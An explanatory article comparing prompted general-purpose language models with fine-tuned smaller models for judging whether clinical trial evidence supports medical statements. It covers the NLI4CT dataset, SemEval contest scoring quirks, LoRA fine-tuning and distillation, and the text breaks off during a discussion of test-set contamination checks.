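# Prompted frontier models and fine-tuned smaller models for checking clinical statements against evidence, and when a person must still check

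## What does it mean for clinical evidence to entail a statement?

Clinical natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a medical passage, such as the results section of a trial report, supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Researchers call the passage the premise and the claim the hypothesis, though "evidence" and "statement" are plainer words for them. The label that a person or model gives to each pair of passage and claim is a verdict.

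People have always checked clinical statements by reading the evidence, but they want software to do it because there is so much to read. In *NLI4CT*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) put the number of available clinical trial reports at over 400,000, far more than anyone planning a treatment can read. Large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) can give verdicts in two ways. A developer can write instructions for a general-purpose model, or train a smaller model further on pairs of statements and evidence that experts have labelled. To compare the two approaches, we first need to know what a verdict means and how researchers score it.

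### Three labels, and sometimes two

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) gives a strict definition based on all situations that are clinically plausible and compatible with the trial's protocol. The evidence entails a statement if the statement is true in every such situation where the evidence is true, and contradicts it if the statement is false in all of them. Otherwise, the label is "not enough information", or "neutral" in some datasets.

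The phrase "clinically plausible" allows for a lot of background knowledge. A report of 14 days of treatment entails "two weeks" because a week has seven days. Medical facts count too. A trial that admits only patients with a WHO performance score below 2 excludes a patient who spends more than half her waking hours in bed or a chair, even though its criteria don't mention this.

*Impact de l’affinage de modèles génératifs pour l’inférence en langue naturelle* (Kebdi, Longuépée and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example of the procedure from NLI4CT, the dataset of breast cancer trial reports that the 2023 paper introduced. The evidence lists adverse events among eight patients. Three had hepatotoxicity (liver damage), and there was one case each of thrombocytopenia (low platelet count), hypertension and pancreatectomy (removal of the pancreas). The statement is that there were ten times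 as many cases of hepatotoxicity as of hypertension and pancreatectomy.

To judge the statement, a reader has to find three of the rows, skip the thrombocytopenia row, and do some arithmetic. "Hypertension and pancreatectomy" could mean the two together or each on its own. Hepatotoxicity was 1.5 times as common as the two together (two cases) and three times as common as either alone (one case each). Neither ratio is ten, and ten times even a single case would be ten patients, but there were only eight. The list and the statement cannot both be true, so the verdict is contradiction.

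Small changes to the statement can change the verdict. "Hepatotoxicity was more common than hypertension" is entailed by the list. "The liver damage went away when treatment stopped" is labelled "not enough information" because the list doesn't include recovery.

NLI4CT has no such third label. Its annotators wrote every statement to be definitely true or definitely false of the report, so two labels are enough within the dataset. Their guidelines warned that statements hedged with words like "maybe" would be thrown out. MedNLI, a dataset built from de-identified hospital notes, uses all three labels. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes each MedNLI example as a short piece of evidence, usually one sentence from a note, paired with a statement that a medical expert wrote.

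A two-label system can mislead when people use it on ordinary questions outside the dataset, because the evidence leaves many of them unanswered and the system must still choose a label. In 2023 Jullien and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to return "Contradiction" whenever the statement did not logically follow. Under that rule, the sentence about recovering from liver damage is labeled a contradiction. A clinician who took that label to mean that the trial had found lasting damage would be mistaken.

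### Supported, true, and right for the patient

Entailment is a relation between two texts, so it can hold even when the evidence is wrong or incomplete. For example, the adverse-event sections of NLI4CT come from the part of each registry entry that covers *serious* adverse events. If a section lists hepatotoxicity in three of eight patients, the statement "Three of the eight patients had hepatotoxicity" is labeled as entailment, even if the registry records milder liver problems elsewhere.

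Jullien and colleagues (2025) also point out that every statement in a trial report or a patient's notes is somebody's assertion and may be wrong. A note in which a doctor diagnoses pneumonia entails that the doctor made that diagnosis, but not that the patient has pneumonia, and test results in the same note may count against the diagnosis. One of the four families of items in their benchmark tests whether a model relies on the evidence or on the speaker's authority.

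Claims about cause need separate care. The same paper defines the causal effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as

CE(T, Y) = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

The average treatment effect is the average outcome if every patient received the treatment, minus the average if none did. It describes the result of an intervention, rather than what is observed in people who happened to take the drug. A trial without a comparison group gives an average only for treated patients. If calcium levels improved after patients took a drug in such a trial, the report supports "calcium improved after treatment" but not "the drug improved calcium", because the levels might have improved anyway.

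The benchmark labels that second statement a contradiction, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition. The report is compatible both with situations in which the drug worked and with situations in which it did nothing, which is how the paper defines neutrality. The mismatch is more obvious in items where the evidence is only a list of side effects and the statement is that the treatment was effective. A model that answered "not enough information" on those items would be following the definition but would be marked wrong, so scores on them partly measure agreement with a labelling convention.

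Even a true and well-supported statement can be wrong for a particular patient. Another item describes a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 25. The statement lists the expected benefits as better blood sugar control, lower cardiovascular risk and long-term kidney protection. Metformin does lower blood sugar, and a trial report could entail that. But below an eGFR of 30 it greatly raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so she should not be on this dose. An entailment verdict on the trial report doesn't account for her kidney function, so someone has to consider it separately.

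### Where people use these verdicts

The most obvious setting is evidence reviews, where reviewers collect the trials on a question and record what each one found. Evidence Inference 2.0, a dataset that Jullien and colleagues list among the forerunners of NLI4CT, turns this task into more than 10,000 questions. Each asks whether a treatment, relative to a comparator, significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. The labels have different names from those in NLI4CT, but the judgement is similar.

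Matching patients to trials fits the entailment format loosely. The evidence is a trial's eligibility criteria, and the statement describes a patient. In NLI4PR, a dataset that Kebdi and colleagues use alongside NLI4CT, entailment means that the patient is eligible and contradiction means that the patient is not. Strictly, the criteria entail nothing about any individual, and the entailment label means that the patient's profile satisfies them. The dataset gives each profile in two versions, one in medical language and one in words a patient might use.

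ClinGen is a resource that collects evidence on which genetic variants cause disease. Its experts tag that evidence with standard codes such as PS3 and BP4. In *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark built on their work, the model receives the variant, the disease, the mode of inheritance, the paper and the description of one code, and must check the code against the paper.

The newest use is checking text that another AI system wrote. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks the facts in AI-written clinical text against the patient's electronic health record, so the record is the evidence and each fact is a statement. The third label, for statements the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, matters most here because the model may have made those statements up.

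### The NLI4CT dataset and its contests

Much of the published comparison between prompted and fine-tuned models rests on NLI4CT, so its construction matters. The makers took 1,000 breast cancer trial reports from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, and divided each into four sections:

- eligibility criteria, the conditions for joining the trial;
- intervention, the type, dose, frequency and duration of the treatments;
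- results, which cover the number of participants and the primary outcome;
- adverse events, the serious ones only.

Four domain experts, one of whom did most of the work, then wrote the statements. An expert saw one section from two different reports and wrote a true statement about it, either about the first report alone or comparing the two. The guidelines called for statements that could not be checked from a single row. The expert then rewrote the true statement as a false one, keeping its style and length where possible, and marked the lines of the report that justified each label. This took about 260 person-hours and produced 2,400 statements: 1,700 for training, 200 for development (choosing settings) and 500 for testing. Around 60% concern one report and the rest compare two. Half are entailments and half contradictions.

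The four sections are only roughly balanced, though the 2023 paper describes them as equally represented. *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Gema, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports 496 training statements on adverse events and 322 on results.

NLI4CT became the basis of two public contests at SemEval, a yearly series in which research teams try their systems on the same language task. The first drew 40 participants to the entailment task (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 7*). The 2024 contest kept the 500 test statements and added 5,000 altered versions of them. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) explain in *SemEval-2024 Task 2* that systems can score well by picking up surface patterns in the wording, and that the altered statements expose the systems that do. Their example starts from a true statement, "The primary trial intervention protocol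 lasts a total of 14 days."

| Alteration | What happens to the example | Meaning | Test statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same claim in other words | Kept | 1,500 |
| Contradiction rephrasing | The protocol now "spans an entire year" | Changed | 1,500 |
| Appended definition | A dictionary-style definition of "lacks energy" goes in front | Kept | 1,500 |
| Numerical paraphrase | 14 days becomes 2 weeks | Kept | 224 |
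| Numerical contradiction | 14 days becomes 3 hours | Changed | 276 |

The organisers used ChatGPT to draft all of these alterations except the appended definitions, which came from a cancer thesaurus, and people corrected the drafts. Few of the alterations are numerical because many statements contain no numbers. The organisers did not alter the training statements, and they kept the kinds of alteration secret until testing closed, though several teams trained on alterations they had made themselves.

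The additions also unbalance the labels, because contradiction rephrasing always yields a false statement. Gema and colleagues count 1,841 entailments and 3,659 contradictions in the full set of 5,500. A system that always answered "contradiction" would be right on 66.5% of the full set, compared with half of the original 500.

### Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the experts' labels. It treats all errors alike, and in medicine they are not alike: telling a reader that a trial supports a claim when it does not is usually worse than missing support that exists. Two further measures separate the errors. Precision for a label is the share of a system's answers with that label that are correct. Recall is the share of the items that really have the label which the system finds. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

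F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label.

A system that ignores the evidence and always answers "entailment" would be right on 250 of the 500 original test statements, because 250 of them are entailments. Its accuracy would be 50% and its precision on that label 0.5. It would find all 250 entailments, so its recall would be 1 and its F1 for entailment would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. It would never answer "contradiction", so its F1 for that label would be 0 and its macro-F1 would be (0.667 + 0) / 2, or 0.333. Reported alone, the entailment F1 of 0.667 would look like the score of a mediocre but working system.

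This matters because the contests' published "Macro F1" is actually F1 for the entailment label. In the results table of the 2023 overview by Jullien and colleagues, one team has a precision of 0.500, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.667, the same numbers as above. Its macro-F1 would be 0.333. The 2024 figures follow the same pattern. Later papers sometimes report a true macro-F1 beside a contest score, as Kebdi and colleagues do with their own results and the 2024 contest's best score of 0.80. The two measures are close for a system that favours neither label, but can be far apart for one that strongly favours either.

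The choice of score has already led to one doubtful conclusion about NLI4CT. The 2023 team tested whether the wording of the statements gave away the labels by training BERT-base, a small encoder model (one that outputs label probabilities rather than text), on the statements without the reports. Its F1 was 0.626, below the 0.66 from always giving the same answer, so they concluded that the dataset has few give-aways. But the model's accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Some of that gap may be luck, since they picked the best training checkpoint by its test score, but ten points is a lot for a model that never saw the evidence.

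For the altered statements, the 2024 organisers defined two more measures. Write y for an original statement, x for an altered version of it, and f for the system's verdict, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. Faithfulness is

Faithfulness = (1/N) × Σ |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|

where the sum runs over the N altered statements whose correct label differs from the original's and whose original the system judged correctly. Each term is 1 if the system changed its verdict and 0 if it did not. A system that accepts "14 days" scores a point for rejecting "3 hours" and nothing for accepting it. Consistency is

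Consistency = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|)

and here the sum runs over the altered statements whose correct label is the same as the original's. The system scores a point for keeping its verdict, even a wrong one. If it rejects both "14 days" and "2 weeks", it is wrong twice and perfectly consistent.

A system that always gives the same answer scores very well on consistency and very badly on faithfulness. Concordia University's 2024 entry came close to this pattern. Its F1 was 0.66 and its faithfulness 0.03, about what a system would get by answering "entailment" nearly every time. The published table gave its consistency as 0.392, but the organisers explained in an official *Erratum* that their code had computed accuracy on these statements by mistake. When they recalculated every team's figure, Concordia's consistency rose to 0.958, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4, in the Edinburgh team's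 entry, rose from 0.775 to 0.843. Papers that quote the original consistency column are therefore reporting accuracy.

The fault may have affected faithfulness too, although according to the erratum it affected consistency alone. Every faithfulness score in the tables by Gema and colleagues is, within rounding, a whole number divided by 864. By the printed formula, N should vary from system to system, since each one judges different originals correctly. A fixed 864 suggests that the code counted every altered statement whose label had flipped. One of their fine-tuned models, Meditron-7B, had an F1 of 0.198, which means it recognised at most about 55 of the 250 entailed originals. It can seldom have gone from a correct "entailment" to a correct "contradiction", yet its faithfulness was 0.956. That score makes sense if faithfulness was measured as accuracy on the flipped statements, because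 a model that hardly ever answers "entailment" would get nearly all of them right. The evidence is circumstantial, but until someone reruns the code, it is safer to read a high faithfulness score from this contest as meaning that the system labelled most of the newly false statements false, which it could also do by answering "contradiction" to everything.

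## How do a prompted general model and a fine-tuned smaller model each reach a verdict?

Both models start from the same two texts, the evidence and the statement to check. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* works through an NLI4CT item in which the evidence is the eligibility section of a trial. The inclusion criteria ask for "Serum 25OHD levels <40 ng/ml" (25OHD is the form of vitamin D that blood tests measure). The statement is "Patients with a Vitamin D deficiency are excluded." People with a deficiency have low levels, so they meet this criterion, and the right verdict is contradiction. A reader who doesn't know what 25OHD is could easily miss this.

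### Getting a label out of generated text

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A prompted model therefore returns text, which the developer must then convert into a verdict.

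The plainest prompt in that paper tells the model only to decide whether the statement is an entailment or a contradiction of the premise, and to answer with just that word. The statement and the evidence come next, followed by the word "Output:", so that the most likely continuation is a label. Gema and colleagues used a similar prompt, with the trial report pasted in first. They limited the answer to eight tokens and always took the most probable token, so that a rerun should give the same verdict.

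Research teams extract the label in different ways. Gema and colleagues took the last label the model named. *Lisbon Computational Linguists at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Guimarães, Martins and Magalhães, 2024) took the first word that matched a list of words such as "yes", "no" and "entailment", and recorded an entailment if none matched. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026), a study of matching patients to trials, accepted only the exact word "Eligible" or "Excluded", ignoring capitals and punctuation, and counted anything else as wrong.

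These rules can change a score a lot. When MistralLite-7B had no examples in its prompt, it returned empty answers, and Gema and colleagues scored it at zero. The Lisbon rule would have counted each empty answer as "entailment", giving an F1 of 0.667.

Developers can also force the output into a schema, a template that lists the permitted fields and values. This prevents malformed answers, but an answer that fits the schema can still be wrong. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) describes this approach for genetic evidence. The models in that study could still answer "not clear", so the paper reports both accuracy and coverage, the share of items on which a model reached a decision.

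The wording of the prompt matters too, and developers often use labelled data to choose it. Guimarães and colleagues wrote five versions of each of four prompt parts, tried all 625 combinations on the 200 development items and kept the best. Some of the best prompt's lead was probably luck, since an accuracy near 70% measured on 200 items has a standard error of about three points. The prompt asks for YES or NO on "whether it is possible to determine the statement's validity", and adds that the trial data should support the statement, which is a different question. The vitamin D evidence shows that the statement is invalid, so a very literal reading of the first question could lead to YES.

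### Reasoning before the verdict

If the model answers in one word, it has to connect 25OHD to vitamin D, and inclusion to exclusion, while computing a single token. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out the intermediate steps first. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model can use those steps when it produces the label. Newer "reasoning" models write such steps without being asked.

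The chain-of-thought answer to the vitamin D item cites the 40 ng/ml limit, treats it as the threshold for deficiency, concludes that the criterion lets these patients in and ends with "Contradiction". The second step is wrong, because doctors usually define deficiency as below about 20 ng/ml. The verdict is still correct, since anyone below 20 is also below 40.

*Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* tries three more elaborate prompts on the same item:

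- Self-critique asks for a draft, a criticism of the draft and a final answer. The draft here was "Entailment", because it missed the link between 25OHD and vitamin D, and the final answer corrected it. A program that read the first label would have recorded the wrong verdict.
- ReAct alternates thoughts, actions and observations. Its designers meant the actions to include real searches, but here the model only simulates them, by checking its own claims against the evidence. On this item the last thought is that the evidence supports the statement, and the next line is "Output: Contradiction".
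- QuaSAR translates the problem into symbols, such as excluded(trial, condition), and reasons over those before answering.

The reasoning can be wrong even when the verdict is right, and in the ReAct case the reasoning contradicts the verdict. A reader can check the steps against the evidence but can't assume that those steps produced the verdict.

The order and length of a prompted model's output also affect whether it reaches a verdict. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, asked models for a label and an explanation within 100 tokens. Some models ran out of tokens before they reached the label, so the team told them to put it first. That solved the problem, but the explanation then came after the decision and could not have informed it. Ibrahim and colleagues let three models reason first, for up to 512 tokens, and between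 20 and 61 of every 200 answers reached the limit without a verdict.

Gema and colleagues allowed 100 tokens for reasoning and took the last label named as the verdict. An answer cut off just after a phrase like "an entailment or a contradiction" would therefore count as a contradiction, even though it gave no verdict.

### Adding labelled examples to the prompt

Few-shot prompting puts some labelled examples before the new item in the prompt. The model conditions on them as it does on any other text in the prompt, and its weights stay the same. The examples show the format of the answer and, to some extent, how to judge.

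The choice of examples can matter a great deal. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, drew five random sets of examples for a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. To reduce this variation they proposed KATE, which picks examples that resemble the item in question:

1. An encoder (a model that turns text into a list of numbers, or vector) converts every labelled training item into a vector.
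2. The same encoder converts the new item.
3. The program measures how close the new vector v is to each training vector w, for example by cosine similarity, (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖).
4. It puts the k closest items into the prompt with their labels, followed by the new item.

On 100 general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten closest examples and 31% with the ten farthest. To test whether the retrieved labels were giving the answer away, the team also classified film reviews by a majority vote of the neighbours' labels, without GPT-3. The vote was 50.2% accurate, no better than chance, while GPT-3 reached 92.0% when it read the same kind of neighbours.

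This matters for clinical statements because similar statements often have opposite labels. The closest matches to the vitamin D statement might be claims about who can enrol in other trials. Their labels depend on those trials, so they don't indicate whether the vitamin D statement is true, but the examples may show the model how to compare a criterion with a claim. *STAYKATE* (2024) reports using the same retrieval method on scientific text, with a newer OpenAI encoder and a small pool of labelled items.

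Gema and colleagues retrieved examples with BM25, an older formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Trial reports are long, so only two examples fit. To get examples with reasoning, they gave GPT-3.5 training items with their correct labels and asked it to explain each label.

More examples in the prompt don't always help. In *CGBench*, GPT-4o checked genetic evidence best with 10 examples and did worse with 20 or 30. Examples that contained only descriptions, without the papers' full text, lowered the score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

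### Scoring the labels with an encoder

An encoder model such as BERT can also give the verdict itself. It reads the statement and the evidence together and produces a vector for the pair, and a small added layer turns that vector into one score per label. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the vitamin D pair gets scores of 0.5 for entailment, 2.0 for contradiction and −0.5 for not enough information. The exponentials are 1.65, 7.39 and 0.61, which add up to 9.64. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.77 and 0.06, so the verdict is contradiction.

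Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a large body of text. For each labelled pair, the software computes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Here the loss is 0.27, but it would have been 1.77 if the correct label had been entailment. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over thousands of pairs. Reisle and colleagues had 6,428 training pairs for their encoders, which learned to give one of three labels and nothing else.

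An encoder of this kind always returns a label and a probability, even if someone pastes in the wrong section of the report, because it has no way to flag unsuitable input. The original BERT also reads at most 512 tokens, while some NLI4CT trial reports exceed 3,000, so developers have to cut the evidence or choose a model that accepts longer input.

Generative models can work this way too. Ibrahim and colleagues trained one version of their system to compare the scores of two tokens, "A" and "B", each standing for a verdict. The model wrote no text, and a softmax converted the two scores into probabilities. Swapping which letter stood for which verdict changed between 2% and 5% of the verdicts. Like an encoder's, these probabilities always add up to 1, but they may not match how often the model is right.

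### Adapting a generative model with LoRA

More often, developers train a generative model to write the answer. They give it the prompt followed by the correct answer, and the loss is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens only. Guimarães and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, to write "Yes" or "No" after the word "Answer:". For the vitamin D item, the target would be "No".

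Adjusting all seven billion weights takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method. Much of a language model consists of large matrices that multiply vectors. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. A compresses the input vector to r numbers and B expands those to a vector of length d, so the correction can respond to only r directions in the input. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to one task needs only a simple change of this kind. They also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

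*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained weights per matrix as r(d + k), with 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical sizes. For a square matrix of that size:

| | Calculation | Weights to train |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 65,536 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 131,072 |

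At rank 8, the developer trains one weight for every 256 in the matrix. Gema and colleagues used rank 16 on three matrices in each layer. One of their models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, has 32 layers, so they trained about 12.6 million weights, under 0.2% of the total. After training, the developer can add BA to W once and store the result, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

LoRA determines which weights change, and the developer chooses what to train them for. Gema and colleagues trained one set of corrections to write the label and another with a triplet loss, max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m). Here a, p and n are the model's internal vectors for a report, a statement it entails and a statement it contradicts, d is distance and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the entailed statement is closer to the report than the contradicted one by at least m. They then averaged the two sets of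 corrections.

### Learning from a larger model's answers

A dataset like NLI4CT has labels but no written reasoning for a small model to copy, so distillation uses reasoning written by a stronger model. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on all 1,900 training and development items with each prompt and kept only the answers whose final label matched the experts' label. Chain-of-thought prompting left about 1,520 answers. The study then randomly selected 500 answers for each prompt and used rank-8 LoRA to train four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion weights) to reproduce the reasoning and the label.

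The filter checks only the label, so it would pass both the chain-of-thought answer with the wrong threshold for deficiency and the ReAct answer that contradicts itself. With two labels, some answers also pass by luck. GPT-4o-mini got 80% of the items right with chain-of-thought prompting. As a simplified illustration, if it had solved 60% and guessed on the rest, it would also have scored 80%, and a quarter of the answers that passed would have been lucky guesses. The filter also discards items that are hard for the larger model, which are the ones where a small model most needs help.

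Training made the small models more likely to give a valid label. Before it, one of them did so only 70.6% of the time with the self-critique prompt. Afterwards, all four did so more than 97% of the time with every reasoning prompt. Training on labels without reasoning slightly lowered their average score, but it considerably improved Guimarães and colleagues' larger model. The small models saw only 500 label-only examples, all from items that GPT-4o-mini had got right without reasoning.

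### What each route fixes in advance

Fine-tuning fixes the set of labels and how the model applies them. To add "not enough information" to an encoder trained on NLI4CT, a hospital needs new labelled examples and another round of training. With a prompted model, it can add the label by editing a sentence in the prompt.

But the prompt also has to explain how to use the labels, and datasets have labeling conventions that an outsider wouldn't guess. In NLI4CT, missing information can count as contradiction. One statement is that a trial has two separate cohorts, but the evidence describes a single daily dose of a drug and mentions no cohorts. The expected verdict is contradiction, on the assumption that the report would have listed any cohorts. A fine-tuned model can learn this convention from its training examples, but the one-sentence prompt doesn't mention it.

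Reisle and colleagues' dataset follows a different labelling rule. It comes from CIViC, a public database of cancer gene variants whose curators want each disease named at the right level of detail. The team therefore created "not enough information" examples by replacing a disease with a broader or narrower term. Under this rule, a paper describing a patient with breast ductal carcinoma doesn't support a claim about "breast cancer", though many readers would say it does. A general model has no basis for applying the rule unless the prompt includes it or examples of it.

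Training can also change how readily a model gives a particular verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues defined "eligible" in their prompts as meeting every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. Before training, their 27-billion-parameter model called only 24% of patient–trial pairs eligible, while human assessors had accepted 56%. Yet it already ranked eligible pairs above excluded ones nearly as well as it did after training. Patient notes are short and leave many criteria unmentioned, so a plausible explanation is that the model applied the definition strictly and the assessors gave patients the benefit of the doubt. If so, the model mainly learned from the examples how lenient the assessors had been.

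## Which approach does better on clinical trial reports?

On NLI4CT, fine-tuning a model has nearly always improved it. Since 2024, though, stronger general models with good prompts have often matched or beaten smaller fine-tuned ones. Confidence in either finding depends on how the systems were scored. Most published scores cover the 500 original test statements, and the contests' "macro-F1" is actually F1 for entailment, so a system that always answers "entailment" gets 0.667. Some later studies use a true macro-F1.

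### The first scores, in 2023

Jullien and colleagues published the first results with the dataset. They fine-tuned six models on the 1,700 training statements and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same task zero-shot. BioBERT and BioMegatron, both pretrained on biomedical text, tied for the highest entailment F1, at 0.644. GPT-3.5 scored 0.604.

All of these F1 scores are below 0.667, the score of a system that ignores the evidence. Accuracy is more informative here. RoBERTa got 64.2% of the statements right, BioBERT 63.8% and GPT-3.5 62.0%. BioBERT got nine more statements right than GPT-3.5 out of 500, which is too few to say that either approach was better. A simple word-matching method, which answered "entailment" whenever the statement and the report shared enough vocabulary, had an F1 of 0.627 but an accuracy of 48.2%, slightly worse than random guessing.

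The comparison also favoured the fine-tuned models because the team kept whichever training checkpoint had the highest F1 on the test set. In a second experiment, they gave the models only the lines of each report that the experts had marked as relevant. BioBERT's best F1 was then 0.667, the same score as always answering "entailment". The match may not be a coincidence, since choosing checkpoints by entailment F1 rewards a model that always gives that answer.

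Fine-tuning did much better in the first contest, also in 2023. *IITK at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Mandal and Modi, 2024) describes two of the contest's strongest systems. One scored 0.856 by comparing the statement with the evidence both sentence by sentence and token by token. The other, which scored 0.834, was Flan-T5-xxl, a generative model that its developers fine-tuned on instructions. Both scores are entailment F1 on the same 500 statements. People also make mistakes on this task. When three volunteers relabelled 100 of the test statements for Jullien and colleagues, they matched the experts' labels 85% of the time on average.

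In 2023, the best fine-tuned systems scored about 25 points higher than prompted GPT-3.5. The dataset's own fine-tuned baselines did not have this lead, so the training method mattered at least as much as the decision to fine-tune.

### GPT-4 against fine-tuned 7B models

The title of the 2024 study by Gema and colleagues advises readers to fine-tune their model unless they have access to GPT-4. The team prompted four open models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, using zero, one or two examples, both with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. They then fine-tuned those four and a fifth, Meditron-7B, a medical adaptation of LLaMA2. Because of limited resources, they ran GPT-4 only without examples.

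Fine-tuning brought a small model much closer to GPT-4 than prompting did. GPT-4 averaged 0.833 over F1, faithfulness and consistency, while the best prompted small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct with reasoning and two examples, averaged 0.589. MistralLite-7B returned empty answers zero-shot but averaged 0.781 after fine-tuning with LoRA.

Averaging those LoRA corrections with the set trained on the triplet loss raised F1 from 0.748 to 0.782 and consistency from 0.722 to 0.737, but lowered faithfulness from 0.873 to 0.839, so the overall average barely moved. (The abstract gives the gain in consistency as 0.152, but the results table shows 0.0152.)

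The table below compares the main results with those of two hypothetical systems that never read the evidence. Their scores follow from the label counts. Of the 5,000 altered statements, 864 appear to have a different label from the original and 4,136 the same label. About 1,591 of those 4,136 are entailments. The published consistency column actually measures accuracy on those 4,136 statements.

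| System | Entailment F1 | Faithfulness | Published consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 0.667 | 0 | 0.385 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, zero-shot | 0.653 | 0.134 | 0.415 |
| MistralLite-7B, fine-tuned and merged | 0.782 | 0.839 | 0.737 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.775 | 0.948 | 0.775 |
| Meditron-7B, fine-tuned | 0.198 | 0.956 | 0.617 |
| Always "contradiction" | 0 | 1 | 0.615 |

On F1 alone, the title would be wrong, since the fine-tuned 7B model is ahead of GPT-4 by 0.007. The advice rests on the altered statements. If faithfulness is also plain accuracy, as seems likely from the arithmetic, GPT-4 correctly labelled 819 of the 864 newly false statements and 3,207 of the other 4,136. It therefore got 80.5% of the altered statements right, compared with 75.5% for MistralLite. Five points is a real advantage, but it is less certain than it would be with 5,000 independent statements,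 because each original has about ten altered versions and a model that misreads the original is likely to misread several of them.

The untuned Mistral-7B-Instruct's F1 of 0.653 is misleading on its own, because all three of its scores are close to those of the system that always answers "entailment". It accepted about 748 of the 864 statements that an alteration had made false.

Meditron has the opposite fault of labeling nearly every statement a contradiction. This is why its faithfulness score is higher than GPT-4's, and its consistency score is within 0.002 of what a model would get by always answering "contradiction".

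Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, found the first pattern independently. Their untuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B both had an F1 of 0.65, with faithfulness of 0.19 and 0.18. They also warn that a model can raise its faithfulness just by predicting more contradictions. That may explain why adding two examples to the prompt of their main model, SOLAR (10.7 billion weights), raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.71 but lowered its faithfulness from 0.90 to 0.83. The examples probably made SOLAR more likely to answer "entailment", which would help with true statements and hurt with newly false ones.

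### Whether the advice held across the contest

The contest results as a whole support the title less than the team's own models do. In the 2024 overview by Jullien and colleagues, seven systems have an entailment F1 of 0.77 or more, and all except GPT-4 were fine-tuned. Two teams tied for the highest F1 at 0.80, one with a fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B and the other, from Lisbon, with a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. NYCU-NLP fine-tuned SOLAR, the same model that the UniBuc team had prompted, and scored 0.78 on F1, 0.92 on faithfulness and 0.81 on published consistency. The average of these three scores, 0.84, equalled GPT-4's.

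A second team that used GPT-4 without fine-tuning scored 0.76 on F1, 0.86 on faithfulness and 0.74 on consistency, so part of GPT-4's lead in robustness came from how one team had set it up. A fair summary of the 2024 contest is that a team could match GPT-4 by fine-tuning a model of about ten billion weights, but this was hard to do well.

Results from fine-tuning DeBERTa, an encoder model, varied widely. The UniBuc team's DeBERTa-v3-large had an F1 of 0.63, lower than a system that always gives the same answer would score, while another team's had 0.77. The UniBuc team had trained only a new output layer and, for one further round, the model's last layer. The other team had added five general-purpose inference datasets to the training data. A third team also reached 0.77 with a large DeBERTa and no extra data, but Jullien and colleagues report that systems with extra training data scored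 on average 0.056 higher in F1 and 0.132 higher in faithfulness than the others.

Some of that extra data consisted of altered statements that the teams wrote to resemble the ones they expected in the test. The organisers note that these systems may do less well on kinds of alteration that were not in their training data. GPT-4 had no such preparation, so its score of 0.948 is probably a better guide to how it would handle a new kind of rewording.

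### Checking whether GPT-4 had seen the test

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a vast amount of internet text, and NLI4CT was partly public before the 2024 contest. If the training text included the test items, the model might have memorized the answers. To test for this, Gema and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first half of each test statement and asked it to write the rest. They measured how often the model's text appeared in the true second half (the "extractable match") and how closely its words matched the original in order (the "partial match").

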